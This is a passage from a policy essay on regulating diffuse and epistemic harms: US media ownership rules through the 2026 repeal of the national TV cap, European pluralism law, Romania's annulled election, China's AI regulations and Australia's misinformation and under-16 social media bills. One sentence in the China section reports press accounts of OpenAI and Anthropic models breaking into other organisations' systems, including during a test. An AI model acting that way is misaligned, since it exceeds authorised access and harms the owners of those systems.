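NBC and CBS sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rules in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943). Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that there are too few frequencies for everyone who wants one, so the government has to choose among applicants, and turning someone down does not by itself violate their freedom of speech. He added that the case would have been "wholly different" if the Commission had chosen among applicants by their political, economic or social views.

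Justice Frank Murphy dissented because he thought the decision gave the Commission much more control over an industry that had come to rival the press as a source of news and opinion. He had some reason to worry, since the Commission's licensing power grew from regulating contracts to regulating what stations broadcast. According to MTSU's *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States*, the ruling became the main basis for content rules such as the fairness doctrine, which required broadcasters to cover public controversies and present opposing views. The Commission applied that doctrine from 1949 until abandoning it in 1987.

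The structural rules also had the intended effect. NBC sold one of its two networks in 1943, and that network became the American Broadcasting Company (ABC), a new competitor to NBC and CBS.

### The newspaper ban of 1975

Newspapers owned many of the early stations. The Commission opened an inquiry into this in 1941 and closed it in 1944 without making a rule. In 1970 it proposed to ban any company from owning a daily newspaper and a broadcast station in the same community, and to break up existing combinations within five years. Nearly 200 parties sent comments, and several submitted studies.

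When the Commission issued the rule in January 1975, it acknowledged that the evidence was weak, since studies conflicted and nobody had shown a pattern of abuse by owners who held both a newspaper and a station. It banned new combinations anyway because it thought "even a small gain in diversity" was worth pursuing. But it decided that "a mere hoped-for gain in diversity" could not justify breaking up existing businesses. It ordered sales only where one company owned a town's only newspaper and either its only broadcast station or its only television station, which affected 16 stations.

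The publishers argued that the Commission had not proved that the ban would produce more varied views. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the rule in 1978. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the lower court that nobody could measure diversity of viewpoint without "making qualitative judgments" that would raise free-speech objections. To prove that joint ownership narrowed the range of opinion, an official would have to decide which opinions counted as different and how much each mattered. The Commission could therefore rely on its experience to conclude that it should not expect real diversity from two outlets with one owner.

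On this reasoning, the demand for proof conflicts with the fear of censorship. Proving harm to belief requires a regulator to grade what people say, so a regulator who must not do that can only act on a prediction. The Court accepted prediction as a basis for regulation, but in the same decade it rejected content rules that seemed milder. In 1974, for example, it unanimously struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised.

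Two years after the newspaper ruling, the same Court struck down the benzene limit for lack of proof. Congress had told the Commission to serve the "public interest" and had given the workplace agency a narrower instruction. Still, American law in 1980 demanded less proof for a rule about who could own a television station than for a rule about a chemical known to cause leukaemia, which is the reverse of what the restraint argument would lead most people to expect.

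### How the rules wore away

The Commission dropped most of the 1941 restrictions on radio networks in 1977, when there were far more stations than in 1941. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 made larger changes. It abolished the national limit on radio ownership, which was then 20 AM and 20 FM stations, and Clear Channel grew from about 40 stations to more than 1,200 within a few years. The Act also raised the national limit for television from 25 to 35 percent of households.

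A less noticed clause mattered as much. It required the Commission to review its ownership rules regularly and decide whether each was still, in words quoted by the legal journalist Amy Howe, "necessary in the public interest as the result of competition". In 2002 the federal appeals court in Washington read this as a presumption in favour of repealing or modifying the rules. It sent the 35 percent limit back to the Commission for a better justification, and struck down a rule against owning a cable system and a television station in the same market because it doubted that the Commission could ever justify it. RCFP (2002), an American press-freedom organisation, noted that the networks had also claimed a violation of free speech, but that the judges did not base their decision on it. A few weeks later, in a case brought by the broadcaster Sinclair, the same court objected that the Commission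 had not explained why it included only television stations when counting a city's independent voices.

After these rulings, the Commission had to produce evidence to keep a rule, whereas in 1978 it could adopt one without measuring diversity.

By the time the Commission relaxed five ownership rules in June 2003 and raised the national television limit to 45 percent, nearly two million people had written or signed petitions in opposition. Congress overrode the Commission in January 2004 and set the limit at 39 percent. Viacom and News Corporation had both already passed the old limit of 35 percent, and the new one was just high enough that neither had to sell any stations. A scattered public had won a concession, though the largest owners had evidently influenced the number. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC Media Ownership Rules* (2007) reported that the rest of the 2003 changes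 had never taken effect because a federal appeals court in Philadelphia had blocked them.

The plaintiff in that court was the Prometheus Radio Project, a group that helps communities start small stations. Over the following years the judges repeatedly told the Commission to find out how looser rules would affect ownership by women and ethnic minorities. The National Association of Broadcasters (2020), which represents station owners, complained that one divided panel had obstructed reform for more than 15 years.

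In 2017 the Republican majority on the Commission repealed the newspaper ban and a similar rule for radio and television stations. The Philadelphia court again objected, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously allowed the repeal in *Federal Communications Commission v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021). The justices accepted that the Commission had poor data on ownership by women and minorities, but noted that it had asked for better data and received none. They held that the law did not require the agency to commission its own studies.

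The Court did not require proof from the Commission when it upheld the newspaper ban in 1978 or its repeal in 2021. Such deference favours whichever side controls the Commission. In *Supreme Court Awards the FCC for Long Neglecting Its Mandate* (2021), Free Press complained that officials had tried to dismantle the limits without studying what happened to ownership. The News Media Alliance, which represents publishers, instead blamed the ban for holding back investment in local news in *Supreme Court Reinstates FCC Media-Ownership Reforms*. Many newspapers had indeed closed by 2021 while the rule kept local broadcasters from buying them.

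### What researchers have found since 1975

Evidence about media ownership and belief is better now than in 1975, mainly because economists have found cases where a channel or owner arrived in some places but not others.

In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan studied how Fox News, a conservative channel launched in October 1996, affected voting. Cable companies added it town by town, and by November 2000 about 20 percent of American towns had it. Which towns got it early was largely a matter of chance, after accounting for differences in population and cable service. Across 9,256 towns, Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections where Fox News was available. About 35 percent of households could watch the channel, so the national effect was roughly 0.15 to 0.2 points, or about 200,000 votes, in an election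 decided by 537 votes in Florida. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox persuaded between 3 and 28 percent of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how viewers are counted.

Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used a different accident, the channel numbers that cable companies assigned without much regard to local politics. People watch a channel more when it has a low number. They estimated that without Fox News the Republican share of the presidential vote would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. The 2008 figure relies on a model of how viewers choose among channels, so it is less certain than a direct comparison of towns.

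These two studies show that television can change votes, but they provide little evidence about concentrated ownership. Fox News added a channel to cable television, so Mill's followers could call its success an example of open debate. The viewers it persuaded had not necessarily become worse at finding out the truth.

Research on Sinclair bears more directly on the purpose of the ownership rules. *Local News and National Politics* (2019), by Martin and Josh McCrain, used transcripts from 743 local stations to compare the stations Sinclair bought in 2017, before and after the sale, with other stations in the same cities. At the stations Sinclair bought, the share of coverage about national politics rose by about 3 percentage points, roughly a quarter above the average, mostly replacing coverage of local politics. Their language also moved to the right. These stations lost a small number of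 viewers, which suggests that the change came from the new owner and not from audience demand.

Matthew Levendusky (2022) found that people in areas with a Sinclair station became less likely to approve of President Obama and to vote for Democratic presidential candidates. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Nicola Mastrorocco and Arianna Ornaghi found that stations covered less local crime after Sinclair bought them. Police then solved violent crimes at a rate about 8 percent lower in the towns that had lost coverage than in nearby towns that local news had seldom covered even before the sales.

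An experiment by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested factual beliefs more directly. In September 2020 they recruited 763 regular Fox News viewers and paid a random subset $15 an hour to watch CNN for up to seven hours a week. After a month, the CNN group was about 5 percentage points more likely to believe that people suffer from long Covid, and also differed on other facts that the two channels covered unequally. Most of them went back to Fox when the payments stopped, and the differences largely disappeared. One source can therefore shape what its audience knows, mainly by leaving things out, but the effect may fade once people hear other sources.

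The best evidence on the other side comes from *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), in which Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured the political language of American daily newspapers by comparing it with that of members of Congress. Readers' own politics accounted for about a fifth of the variation in slant, and the identity of the owner for far less. If papers mostly give readers what they already like, limits on ownership will do little to widen the range of opinion. The Sinclair studies suggest that this pattern does not hold for every owner, and perhaps holds less well for local television, where viewers often choose a station for its weather forecast or its presenters.

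Nobody has yet shown how much an ownership limit improves a whole population's beliefs. But by the mid-2020s, the evidence that owners matter was far stronger than the evidence the Commission had when it wrote the newspaper ban.

### The national limit and the Nexstar merger in late 2026

On 6 August 2026 the Commission voted two to one to repeal the 39 percent limit. The order, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 12 November, takes effect on 11 January 2027. The Commission based the repeal on "seismic changes" in the media market and will now review large mergers one by one for their effects on local service, competition and diversity of viewpoint.

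The limit had already weakened. Since 1985 the Commission had counted only half the homes that a station on ultra-high frequencies (UHF) could reach, because UHF signals used to be poorer. Digital broadcasting ended that disadvantage in 2009, but the discount remained for most of the following years. Nexstar, the country's largest owner of local stations, could therefore reach about 70 percent of households and still be counted as reaching 39 percent.

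Nexstar agreed in August 2025 to buy a rival, Tegna, for $6.2 billion. Together their stations would reach about 80 percent of households. The Commission approved the deal in March 2026 and a court issued an injunction blocking it soon afterwards, according to Techdirt's hostile account, *Court Blocks Republican Push To (Further) Dominate And Destroy Local Broadcast News* (2026). In July, the D.C. Circuit threw out a separate challenge to the approval (Jacobson, 2026, *D.C. Appeals Court Sides With FCC, Dismisses Nexstar-TEGNA Approval Appeal*). On the day the Commission repealed the limit, a federal judge found that Nexstar had violated the injunction by appointing members of Tegna's board (Bastidas, 2026, *Judge Says Nexstar Violated Tegna Merger Preliminary Injunction With Board Appointments*). Appeal judges heard arguments about the injunction on 17 November (Jacobson, 2026, *Ninth Circuit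 Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*).

The main legal barrier to the largest merger in local television is an antitrust case led by thirteen state attorneys general, which produced the injunction. They need to show that the merger would harm competition, but not that it would leave viewers worse informed.

A coalition of media unions and campaign groups has also asked the federal appeals court in San Francisco to suspend the repeal, arguing that Congress required the limit in 2004, according to Butts (2026) in *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*. The Commission replies that Congress told it only to "modify its rules", and that a power to modify a rule includes the power to change it again. Two trade groups representing cable and satellite companies filed similar challenges in Washington, according to Jacobson (2026) in *As Expected, FCC Sued Over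 National TV Owner Cap Deletion*. Cable companies pay to carry local stations, and a larger station owner can charge them more. Like manufacturers whose equipment a pollutant ruins, they therefore have a concentrated interest in defending a rule against a diffuse harm.

The repeal may also bring back the danger that advocates of restraint fear most, because case-by-case review of "viewpoint diversity" lets officials decide which owners deserve approval, while a fixed limit gives them nothing to bargain with. An expert quoted by Manfredi (2026), in *FCC Killed the Broadcast TV Ownership Cap*, warned that the Commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, could now "shake down broadcasters". Such pressure was already a concern in September 2025, when Nexstar needed approval for the Tegna deal. Carr publicly threatened action over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and within hours Nexstar announced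 that its ABC stations would stop showing his programme. Nexstar said that it had decided on its own and had not spoken to the Commission. Whether or not that is true, a company waiting for approval had a strong reason to please Carr.

### Europe's version

European countries more often ask a regulator to judge how much influence an owner would have. German law presumes that a broadcaster has a dominant influence on opinion if its channels attract 30 percent of the television audience. In 2006 a German commission used this law to stop the publisher Axel Springer from buying the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1, which had about 22 percent. The commission counted the readership of Springer's tabloid *Bild* as equivalent to another 17 percent of the television audience and, with other holdings, reached a total of 42 percent. In 2014 Germany's highest administrative court ruled that the commission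 had been wrong to block the deal. The conversion shows how hard it is to measure influence over opinion, even when regulators don't judge what anyone says.

Hungary is the clearest European example of what happens when officials have an interest in concentrated media ownership. In 2018 owners friendly to the government gave more than 400 news outlets to a single foundation, and the government exempted the transfer from competition review by declaring it of national strategic importance.

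Partly in response to cases like this, the European Union adopted the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied in full since 8 August 2025. Member states must assess whether a large media merger would harm pluralism and editorial independence, separately from any competition review, and news companies must disclose who owns them. The Act sets no limit on ownership, and national authorities still make the final decision on mergers, though they must take account of the opinions of a board of European regulators. Hungary asked the EU's top court to annul the Act in 2024, and in December 2025 the European Commission opened proceedings against Hungary for failing to comply with it.

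### The dates

For American broadcasting, the first credible warning is Johnson's speech of 1926. The first binding rule is the Radio Act of 1927, one year later, and the first rule that cut exposure is the set of network rules that the Supreme Court upheld in 1943, after 17 years. Tobacco took 15 and 17 years from a warning backed by statistics, and leaded petrol took 50 and 53. The later history of the rules looks like this:

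| Rule | Adopted | Repealed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on radio networks' contracts | 1941, upheld 1943 | Mostly in 1977 |
| National limit on radio stations | By 1953 | 1996 |
| Ban on owning a newspaper and a station in one community | 1975 | 2017, upheld 2021 |
| National limit on television stations | By 1953, as a number of stations; 39 percent of households from 2004 | 2026, effective January 2027 unless a court intervenes |

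How long regulation took depends partly on which warning one counts from. The newspaper ban came 34 years after the Commission's first inquiry into newspaper owners in 1941, and it broke up very few existing combinations. Radio was also unusually easy to regulate. Every station needed a licence, which American regulators cannot require of newspapers or AI providers, and in 1927 the networks were too new to put up much resistance.

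Even with these qualifications, governments can use structural rules to regulate a diffuse epistemic harm before anybody has proved it. Fear of censorship did not prevent the rules and does not explain why most of them have gone. Judges rejected the free-speech objection in 1943 and 1978, and declined to rely on it in 2002. Instead, companies that wanted to grow lobbied against the limits, the number of channels rose, and from 1996 the law made the Commission justify the rules again every few years.

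A rule based on a prediction is hard to defend in that kind of review. The EPA could defend its lead limits with blood tests, but the Commission never measured the variety of opinion in towns where it had kept newspapers and stations under separate ownership, partly because the Supreme Court had agreed that such a measurement would be improper. As a result, nobody could say by 2017 how much diversity the ban had preserved.

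## The view that the pattern is weaker than it looks

Congress regulated radio a year after Luther Johnson's warning, when the harm to listeners was still a prediction. Sceptics think such cases are common, and that people remember unrepresentative examples, which lead them to believe that diffuse and epistemic harms are regulated slowly.

### Quick action against dangerous ideas

Johannes Gutenberg's press was working in the German city of Mainz by the early 1450s. In 1486 the city's archbishop set up a commission of scholars to approve German translations before anyone printed or sold them. Henry VIII required a licence for every book in English in 1538, 62 years after William Caxton opened England's first press.

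Those long delays include decades when few rulers saw printing as a threat. Rulers moved faster once they did. Martin Luther published his attack on the sale of indulgences in October 1517, and in May 1521 the Holy Roman Emperor banned his books and ordered that new books be censored. One night in October 1534, French Protestants put up posters attacking the Catholic Mass in Paris and several other towns. Francis I banned all printing in France less than three months later, though the ban proved unworkable and he suspended it within weeks. The posters meet most of Thomas Birkland's conditions for a focusing event, so a sudden event can evidently lead to rules about belief as well as medicine.

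In the United States, a House committee began investigating Nazi propaganda in 1934 and recommended in February 1935 that foreign governments' publicity agents should have to register. Roosevelt signed the Foreign Agents Registration Act on 8 June 1938, four years after the investigation began and in the same month as the drug law that followed Elixir Sulfanilamide. The act was a structural rule that made these agents tell the State Department whom they worked for and on what terms, but did not restrict what they could say.

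In the comics panic of the following decade, legislators acted on poor evidence. In 1948 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham began campaigning against crime and horror comics, which he blamed for juvenile delinquency. That November two boys in British Columbia who read crime comics shot and killed a passing motorist, and by the end of 1949 Canada had made it a crime to publish or sell such comics. Britain passed its own law in 1955. The American Senate held hearings in April 1954. By October the publishers had adopted a code that banned the words "horror" and "terror" from titles, so Congress never passed a law. In 2012 the library scholar Carol Tilley compared Wertham's book with his case notes and found that he had altered and exaggerated his evidence.

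Wertham feared violence more than false belief, so comics are an imperfect example of epistemic harm. But the panic over comics shows that legislators do not always wait for proof. People who favour restraint in regulating belief would also cite it as a reason to go slowly.

### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, an independent polling at about 5 percent, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.94 percent of the vote. Four days later the country's defence council reported cyber-attacks on the election and said that TikTok had given one candidate, evidently Georgescu, massive exposure without labelling his videos as campaign material. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. President Klaus Iohannis declassified the intelligence notes on 4 December. On 6 December, two days before the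 second round, the court unanimously annulled the whole election on its own initiative. The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) gives this chronology.

*Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) summarises the court's reasons, which included the misuse of platforms' algorithms, the hidden use of AI, missing labels, and a campaign that had declared no spending. The labelling and spending rules already existed, and an official can enforce them without deciding whether a candidate's claims are true. But the court also found that the campaign had misinformed voters and distorted their choice, and it gave no estimate of how many votes had changed. Two weeks after the ruling, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that one of the TikTok campaigns that had helped Georgescu began as a campaign paid for by the National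 Liberal Party, then in government.

Critics objected to both the evidence and the procedure. *Romania Constitutional Court annuls presidential election* (2024), from the Polish research centre OSW, called the evidence vague and quoted Elena Lasconi, who would have faced Georgescu in the second round, as saying that the ruling was "trampling on democracy". *INTERVIU Fost președinte CCR* (Novacovici and Hera, 2026) reported that Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the court, called the annulment a black stain on its history. *Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din 2024* (Ilie, 2026) reported that the court's current president, Simina Tănăsescu, has defended it as a warning to the world about digital technology and AI. The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's complaint without deciding who was right, because the right to free elections he relied on normally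 covers only the election of a legislature.

Fear of interfering with belief did not hold the Romanian court back. However, an election has a date, a winner and a result that a court can cancel, which makes the feared harm concentrated. The case is therefore evidence against the idea that epistemic harms always get the slowest response, but it fits the idea that concentrated harms get a quick one. The court was also applying existing law, so its twelve days are not comparable with the years legislators took to act on leaded petrol.

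### China's rules on algorithms and generative AI

China is a stronger case for the sceptic because its rules also cover gradual influence on opinion. As HSF Kramer, a law firm, explains, the country has no unified AI regulation but has written separate rules for particular uses. The Cyberspace Administration, which controls the internet, led the work on four of them:

| In force from | Subject | Main requirements |
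|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Promote "mainstream values"; do not manipulate lists of trending topics; let users turn off personalised recommendations |
| 10 January 2023 | Synthetic media, such as altered faces and voices | Check users' identities; get consent from the person whose face or voice is edited; label material that could mislead |
| 15 August 2023 | Generative AI offered to the public | Uphold "core socialist values"; use lawful training data; take effective steps to make output more accurate |
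| 1 September 2025 | Labels on AI-generated content | Add visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data; platforms must check for them; nobody may remove or forge them |

The first three rules place extra duties on services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers of these services must register their algorithms with the regulator and carry out security assessments. A small company with a popular news feed may therefore face more scrutiny than a large one whose algorithm schedules factory work.

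China's generative AI rule took effect eight and a half months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Congress took about as long to pass the 1938 drug law after the first deaths. An earlier draft of the Chinese rule would have required everything a model generated to be true and accurate. The final version requires only effective measures to improve accuracy, presumably because no company could have complied with the draft. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee added a test. Companies must ask their model questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 percent of a sample of its answers must be acceptable. The committee listed 31 risks for the questions to cover, starting with content that incites people to overthrow the state.

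Rules on catastrophic risk came later and are less developed. The standards committee published a voluntary AI safety framework in 2024. According to China Daily, the revision a year later moved from a fixed list of risks to managing them over a system's whole life cycle. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development* (2025) reported that lawmakers had added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026. In April 2026 the government issued trial rules for committees that review the ethics of AI projects. Under the draft, available in American translation as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, the committees must confirm that a system does not endanger human lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party.

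On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, announced a broader plan. *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险* (周, 2026) reports that under the plan China will speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and write safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. It will also let companies try new products under supervision, and press them to disclose risks and report incidents. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day that the country still had no national law specifically on AI. The announcement came four years and eight months after the first binding rule on AI and opinion.

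This reverses the order that the claim predicts, but there are two reasons for caution. In 2022 recommendation algorithms already chose what hundreds of millions of Chinese people saw, while catastrophic AI risk was a forecast. A government that regulated each danger as it arrived would have followed the same order. The turn towards safety standards also came after sudden events, as the attention view predicts. Wang said that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world that year, according to 新浪财经's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026). 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) links the timing to two of them: OpenAI's models broke into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems three times.

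### Whom the quick rules protect

An obvious reply to most of these cases is that governments act quickly against threats to themselves and slowly against harm to the public's ability to learn the truth. Kings licensed printers to protect the crown and the church, and China's regulators ask that chatbots uphold the values of the party that appoints them. Such rules often make it harder for people to find things out. If people who used to consult separate sources now consult chatbots that all keep to one political line, they will make the same errors more often.

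The reply is largely right, but it does not apply to every case. China's labels help readers judge where a picture came from, and the option to turn off personalised recommendations gives users some control over what they see. The American law of 1938 let readers find out who was paying for propaganda, although the government later misused it. In 1951 prosecutors charged the Black scholar and campaigner W. E. B. Du Bois, then 82, with failing to register as a foreign agent because he had helped circulate a petition against nuclear weapons. The judge acquitted him.

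The reply also brings the claim closer to the interests view. Mancur Olson's argument was about small groups with a lot at stake, and a government that might lose power is such a group. It has lawyers and police, and it does not need to lobby anyone. An influence spread thinly over millions of readers can therefore be a concentrated threat to a ruler. This would explain why China's regulators paid so much attention to services that can mobilise people.

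But if defenders of the claim can dismiss every counterexample because somebody in power benefited, no evidence could count against it. They need to decide in advance what makes a rule protective of the public. They could ask whether the rule also binds the government, whether an independent court can review it, and whether it leaves people with more sources of information or fewer. China's rule on generative AI would do badly on these questions, while the American limits on radio networks would do fairly well.

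### Disasters that changed little

Sceptics also question whether disasters lead to rules. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) tested this on 85 countries in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*. Each government had rated its own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 goals for reducing disaster risk. The researchers compared the change in each country's average score between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with how frequent and severe its disasters had been in the first period, relative to its own history.

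About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but those with unusually bad disasters improved no more than the rest, if anything slightly less. The result held whether the researchers counted deaths, people affected, economic losses or the number of events. Chile and Japan both suffered losses far above their long-term averages. Chile then reported the second-largest improvement of any country, while Japan's score did not change, even though the 2011 earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima nuclear accident.

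Japan also shows the limits of these scores. In 2012 it replaced its nuclear regulator with a more independent one, which set stricter safety standards. That is a large change by most measures, but it had no visible effect on a score that averages 22 general goals. Governments also score themselves. And storms and earthquakes, unlike medicines, have no manufacturer to regulate. The study is good evidence that disasters do not reliably make governments better prepared, but much weaker evidence about whether a poisoned medicine leads to a law.

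### Countries that were early on one danger and late on another

*Asbestos, leaded petrol, and other aberrations* (Coad, Biggi and Giuliani, 2021) lists the years in which countries banned leaded petrol, asbestos, the pesticide DDT, smoking in public places and plastic bags, and required drivers to wear seatbelts. Countries that acted early on one of these were not much more likely to act early on another. National income was also often a poor predictor of early action. The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972, but it did not ban the last type of asbestos still in use until 2024 and has no national ban on indoor smoking. Bangladesh, a much poorer country, was the first to ban thin plastic bags, in 2002.

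Most of these harms are diffuse, and leaded petrol harms people in much the same way everywhere. Japan had stopped selling it for cars by the late 1980s, but Algeria did so only in 2021. How thinly a harm is spread therefore cannot explain most of the difference between countries. The same countries did not lead on most of the bans, so the difference is not simply that some governments are better at dealing with diffuse harm.

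This does not refute the main claim, because Coad and colleagues did not compare diffuse harms with concentrated ones. Their data would look the same even if all six rules had come decades later than rules against poisoned medicines in every country. The year of a ban is also an imperfect measure of how fast a government acts, since a country may have had few cars or joined an international agreement that set the date.

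### How memory can create a pattern

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases partly because of the result that one is trying to explain. Suppose a country faces 100 disasters and 100 slow harms, and passes a law within five years for exactly 20 of each. The type of harm makes no difference. But historians like stories in which a tragedy leads to reform, so they write about 18 of the 20 disasters that produced a law and only 8 of the other 80. They also like scandals about ignored warnings, so they write about 40 of the 80 slow harms that produced no quick law and only 4 of the 20 that did:

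| | Share with a quick law, all cases | Cases historians write about | Share of those with a quick law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disasters | 20 of 100 (20%) | 26 | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| Slow harms | 20 of 100 (20%) | 44 | 4 of 44 (9%) |

A careful reader of all these histories would conclude that disasters are more than seven times as likely to produce a quick law. Reading more would not correct that estimate, because nobody wrote about the missing cases.

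The published record seems to favor cases of slow regulation. In the opening part of its 2013 volume, the European Environment Agency gives one chapter to false alarms and nine to hazards that governments ignored. Leaded petrol and tobacco are famous partly because regulation took so long. Fewer people remember that the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons in 1978, four years after the first warning and seven years before scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer. The victims would have been people whose skin cancers nobody could trace to a spray can.

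Selection could explain some of the pattern or nearly all of it, and the invented figures cannot show which. The same objection applies to the sceptic's examples, since historians also enjoy telling the stories of the Paris posters and the comics panic.

### What a fair test would need

In a fair test, researchers would list every hazard that one kind of source had raised, such as all the dangers that parliamentary inquiries reported in a given decade, before checking what happened to each. The list would include warnings that proved false and harms that governments never regulated.

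*Implementation of National Policies for a Total Asbestos Ban* shows how to account for hazards that still have no rule. It covers 108 countries that had ever used asbestos, whether or not they banned it, and uses survival analysis, a method medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. For each year, the method calculates what share of the countries still without a ban adopt one. A country that has gone 40 years without a ban therefore adds 40 years of waiting to the analysis, whereas a simple average of ban dates would leave it out.

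Someone who did not know the outcomes would then have to classify each harm as concentrated or diffuse, and separately as physical or epistemic. Researchers would also need to record how many people each hazard hurt, how strong the evidence was at the time, and how well organised its defenders were, since a slow poison may also differ from a sudden one in having a rich manufacturer to defend it. They would then record the first binding rule, the first rule that reduced exposure, and whether that rule lasted.

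The test would need a fairly large number of cases. If governments passed a rule within five years for 40 percent of concentrated harms and 20 percent of diffuse ones, researchers would need about 80 of each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. They could find 80 dated warnings about physical hazards, but probably not about slow harms to collective belief, because few of those warnings have a clear date. A smaller comparison between two harms from the same industry, in the same countries and at the same time, may be more useful there.

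## Social media as a test, with two kinds of harm in one industry

Critics blame social media for harming both teenagers' mental health and what people know and believe about politics. Both complaints concern the same few companies, among them Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), Google (which owns YouTube), TikTok and X. These companies send the same lobbyists to the same legislatures on both issues. If lawmakers regulate one harm sooner, the companies' political strength cannot fully explain the difference, because it is nearly the same for both.

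The harm to teenagers is only partly concentrated. Most of it, if it exists, consists of slightly higher rates of anxiety and depression among millions of children, so most victims can't be individually identified. A few can be, whereas harm to political beliefs seldom produces identifiable victims. The comparison is imperfect because age limits protect children, while rules about political misinformation mostly concern adults.

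### Australia's two bills

On 24 November 2024 Australia's communications minister, Michelle Rowland, abandoned a bill on online misinformation. According to the Australian Government's *Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill 2024* (2024), there was "no pathway" through the Senate. Four days later the Senate passed a ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which Rowland had introduced the previous week.

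The misinformation bill took far longer to prepare. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee (2024) traces it to December 2017, when the government ordered the competition regulator to investigate digital platforms. The regulator reported in 2019 that algorithms were encouraging the spread of misinformation. Several companies then signed a voluntary code, which the Australian Communications and Media Authority, the broadcasting regulator, repeatedly found inadequate. A conservative government promised a law in March 2022 but lost office two months later. The Labor government that replaced it published a draft in June 2023 and received more than 24,000 responses, many of them about censorship. It brought a narrower bill to parliament in September 2024.

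The bill would have made platforms publish an assessment of the risks from misinformation on their services, their policies for dealing with it, and a plan for teaching users to judge what they read. The Authority could have demanded records, approved an enforceable industry code, or written its own standard if the industry's efforts failed. It could not have ordered a platform to remove a particular post unless bots or fake accounts were spreading it. SBS News' *'No pathway'* reported that fines could have reached 5 percent of a company's global revenue.

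Most of these duties concerned systems and paperwork, but they all depended on a definition of false content. Misinformation meant material that was "reasonably verifiable as false, misleading or deceptive" and reasonably likely to contribute to serious harm. The bill listed six such harms: damage to elections, public health, critical infrastructure or the economy, vilification of groups, and deliberate injury to people. It exempted parody, professional news, and reasonable academic, artistic, scientific and religious material. Even this bill did not treat a worse-informed public as a harm in itself.

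The Nationals senators collected many of the objections to the bill. Lorraine Finlay, the human rights commissioner, warned against letting any single body decide what counts as misinformation without strong safeguards. The Victorian Bar, which represents barristers, was astonished that the government's explanatory memorandum said misinformation could include opinions and invective, which nobody can verify. Google thought the definitions were so unclear that it would have to remove material it should leave up. The platforms' trade association, DIGI, complained that its members would become "the sole arbiters of truth online", and the media company Nine called the bill censorship. One parliamentary committee pointed out that platforms would have a reason to remove posts but none to protect free expression.

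Most of these are versions of the free-speech argument for going slowly. *Senator Sharma's Additional Comments* opposed ever introducing such a bill again. But other opponents wanted a different law. The Australian Greens called misinformation a growing danger to democracy, but objected that the bill would leave platforms to determine what is true. They wanted a law aimed at algorithms. *Dissenting Report from Senator David Pocock* asked for a law that would give researchers access to platform data, as European researchers have. A bill about algorithms and data, with no definition of falsehood, would at least have come close to passing. Labor held 25 of the 76 Senate seats, so with the Greens' eleven votes and Pocock's it would have had 37, two short of a majority.

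The Social Media Minimum Age Act has a simpler design. Platforms must take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from having accounts, and face penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars (about US$33 million at the time) if they fail. Children and parents face no penalty. The Act resembles a structural rule because it applies regardless of a post's content.

Technology companies and human rights groups also opposed the law, and more than 140 academics and other specialists signed a letter calling a ban too blunt. International IDEA's *Australia* (2024) records worries about enforcement, privacy, free speech and young people's social connections, and says parliament rushed the law through. The public had about one day to comment. The Nationals senators had complained that seven working days were too few for the misinformation bill, yet the conservative opposition, which includes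 their party, supported the ban. The House passed it by 102 votes to 13 and the Senate by 34 to 19.

### Why one passed and the other failed

Named victims helped the ban. Bereaved parents lobbied for it, and News Corp's Australian newspapers had campaigned since May 2024 with stories of children who had died. But misinformation had a focusing event too. In April 2024, after a man killed six people at a Sydney shopping centre, social media users wrongly named a 20-year-old student as the killer. The student was an identifiable victim of a false claim, in a case the whole country was following. The opposition sounded willing to support tougher rules that month, but it voted against the misinformation bill in November.

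The platforms opposed both bills, and the one that failed had the larger maximum fine. It would have been 5 percent of revenue, or about $6.7 billion for Meta based on its 2023 revenue of $135 billion. That is some 200 times the maximum fine under the age limit. The age limit could also hurt the platforms beyond the fine, because a company that loses 13-year-old users may have fewer adult customers later. Still, its passage shows that the platforms could not block every rule they disliked.

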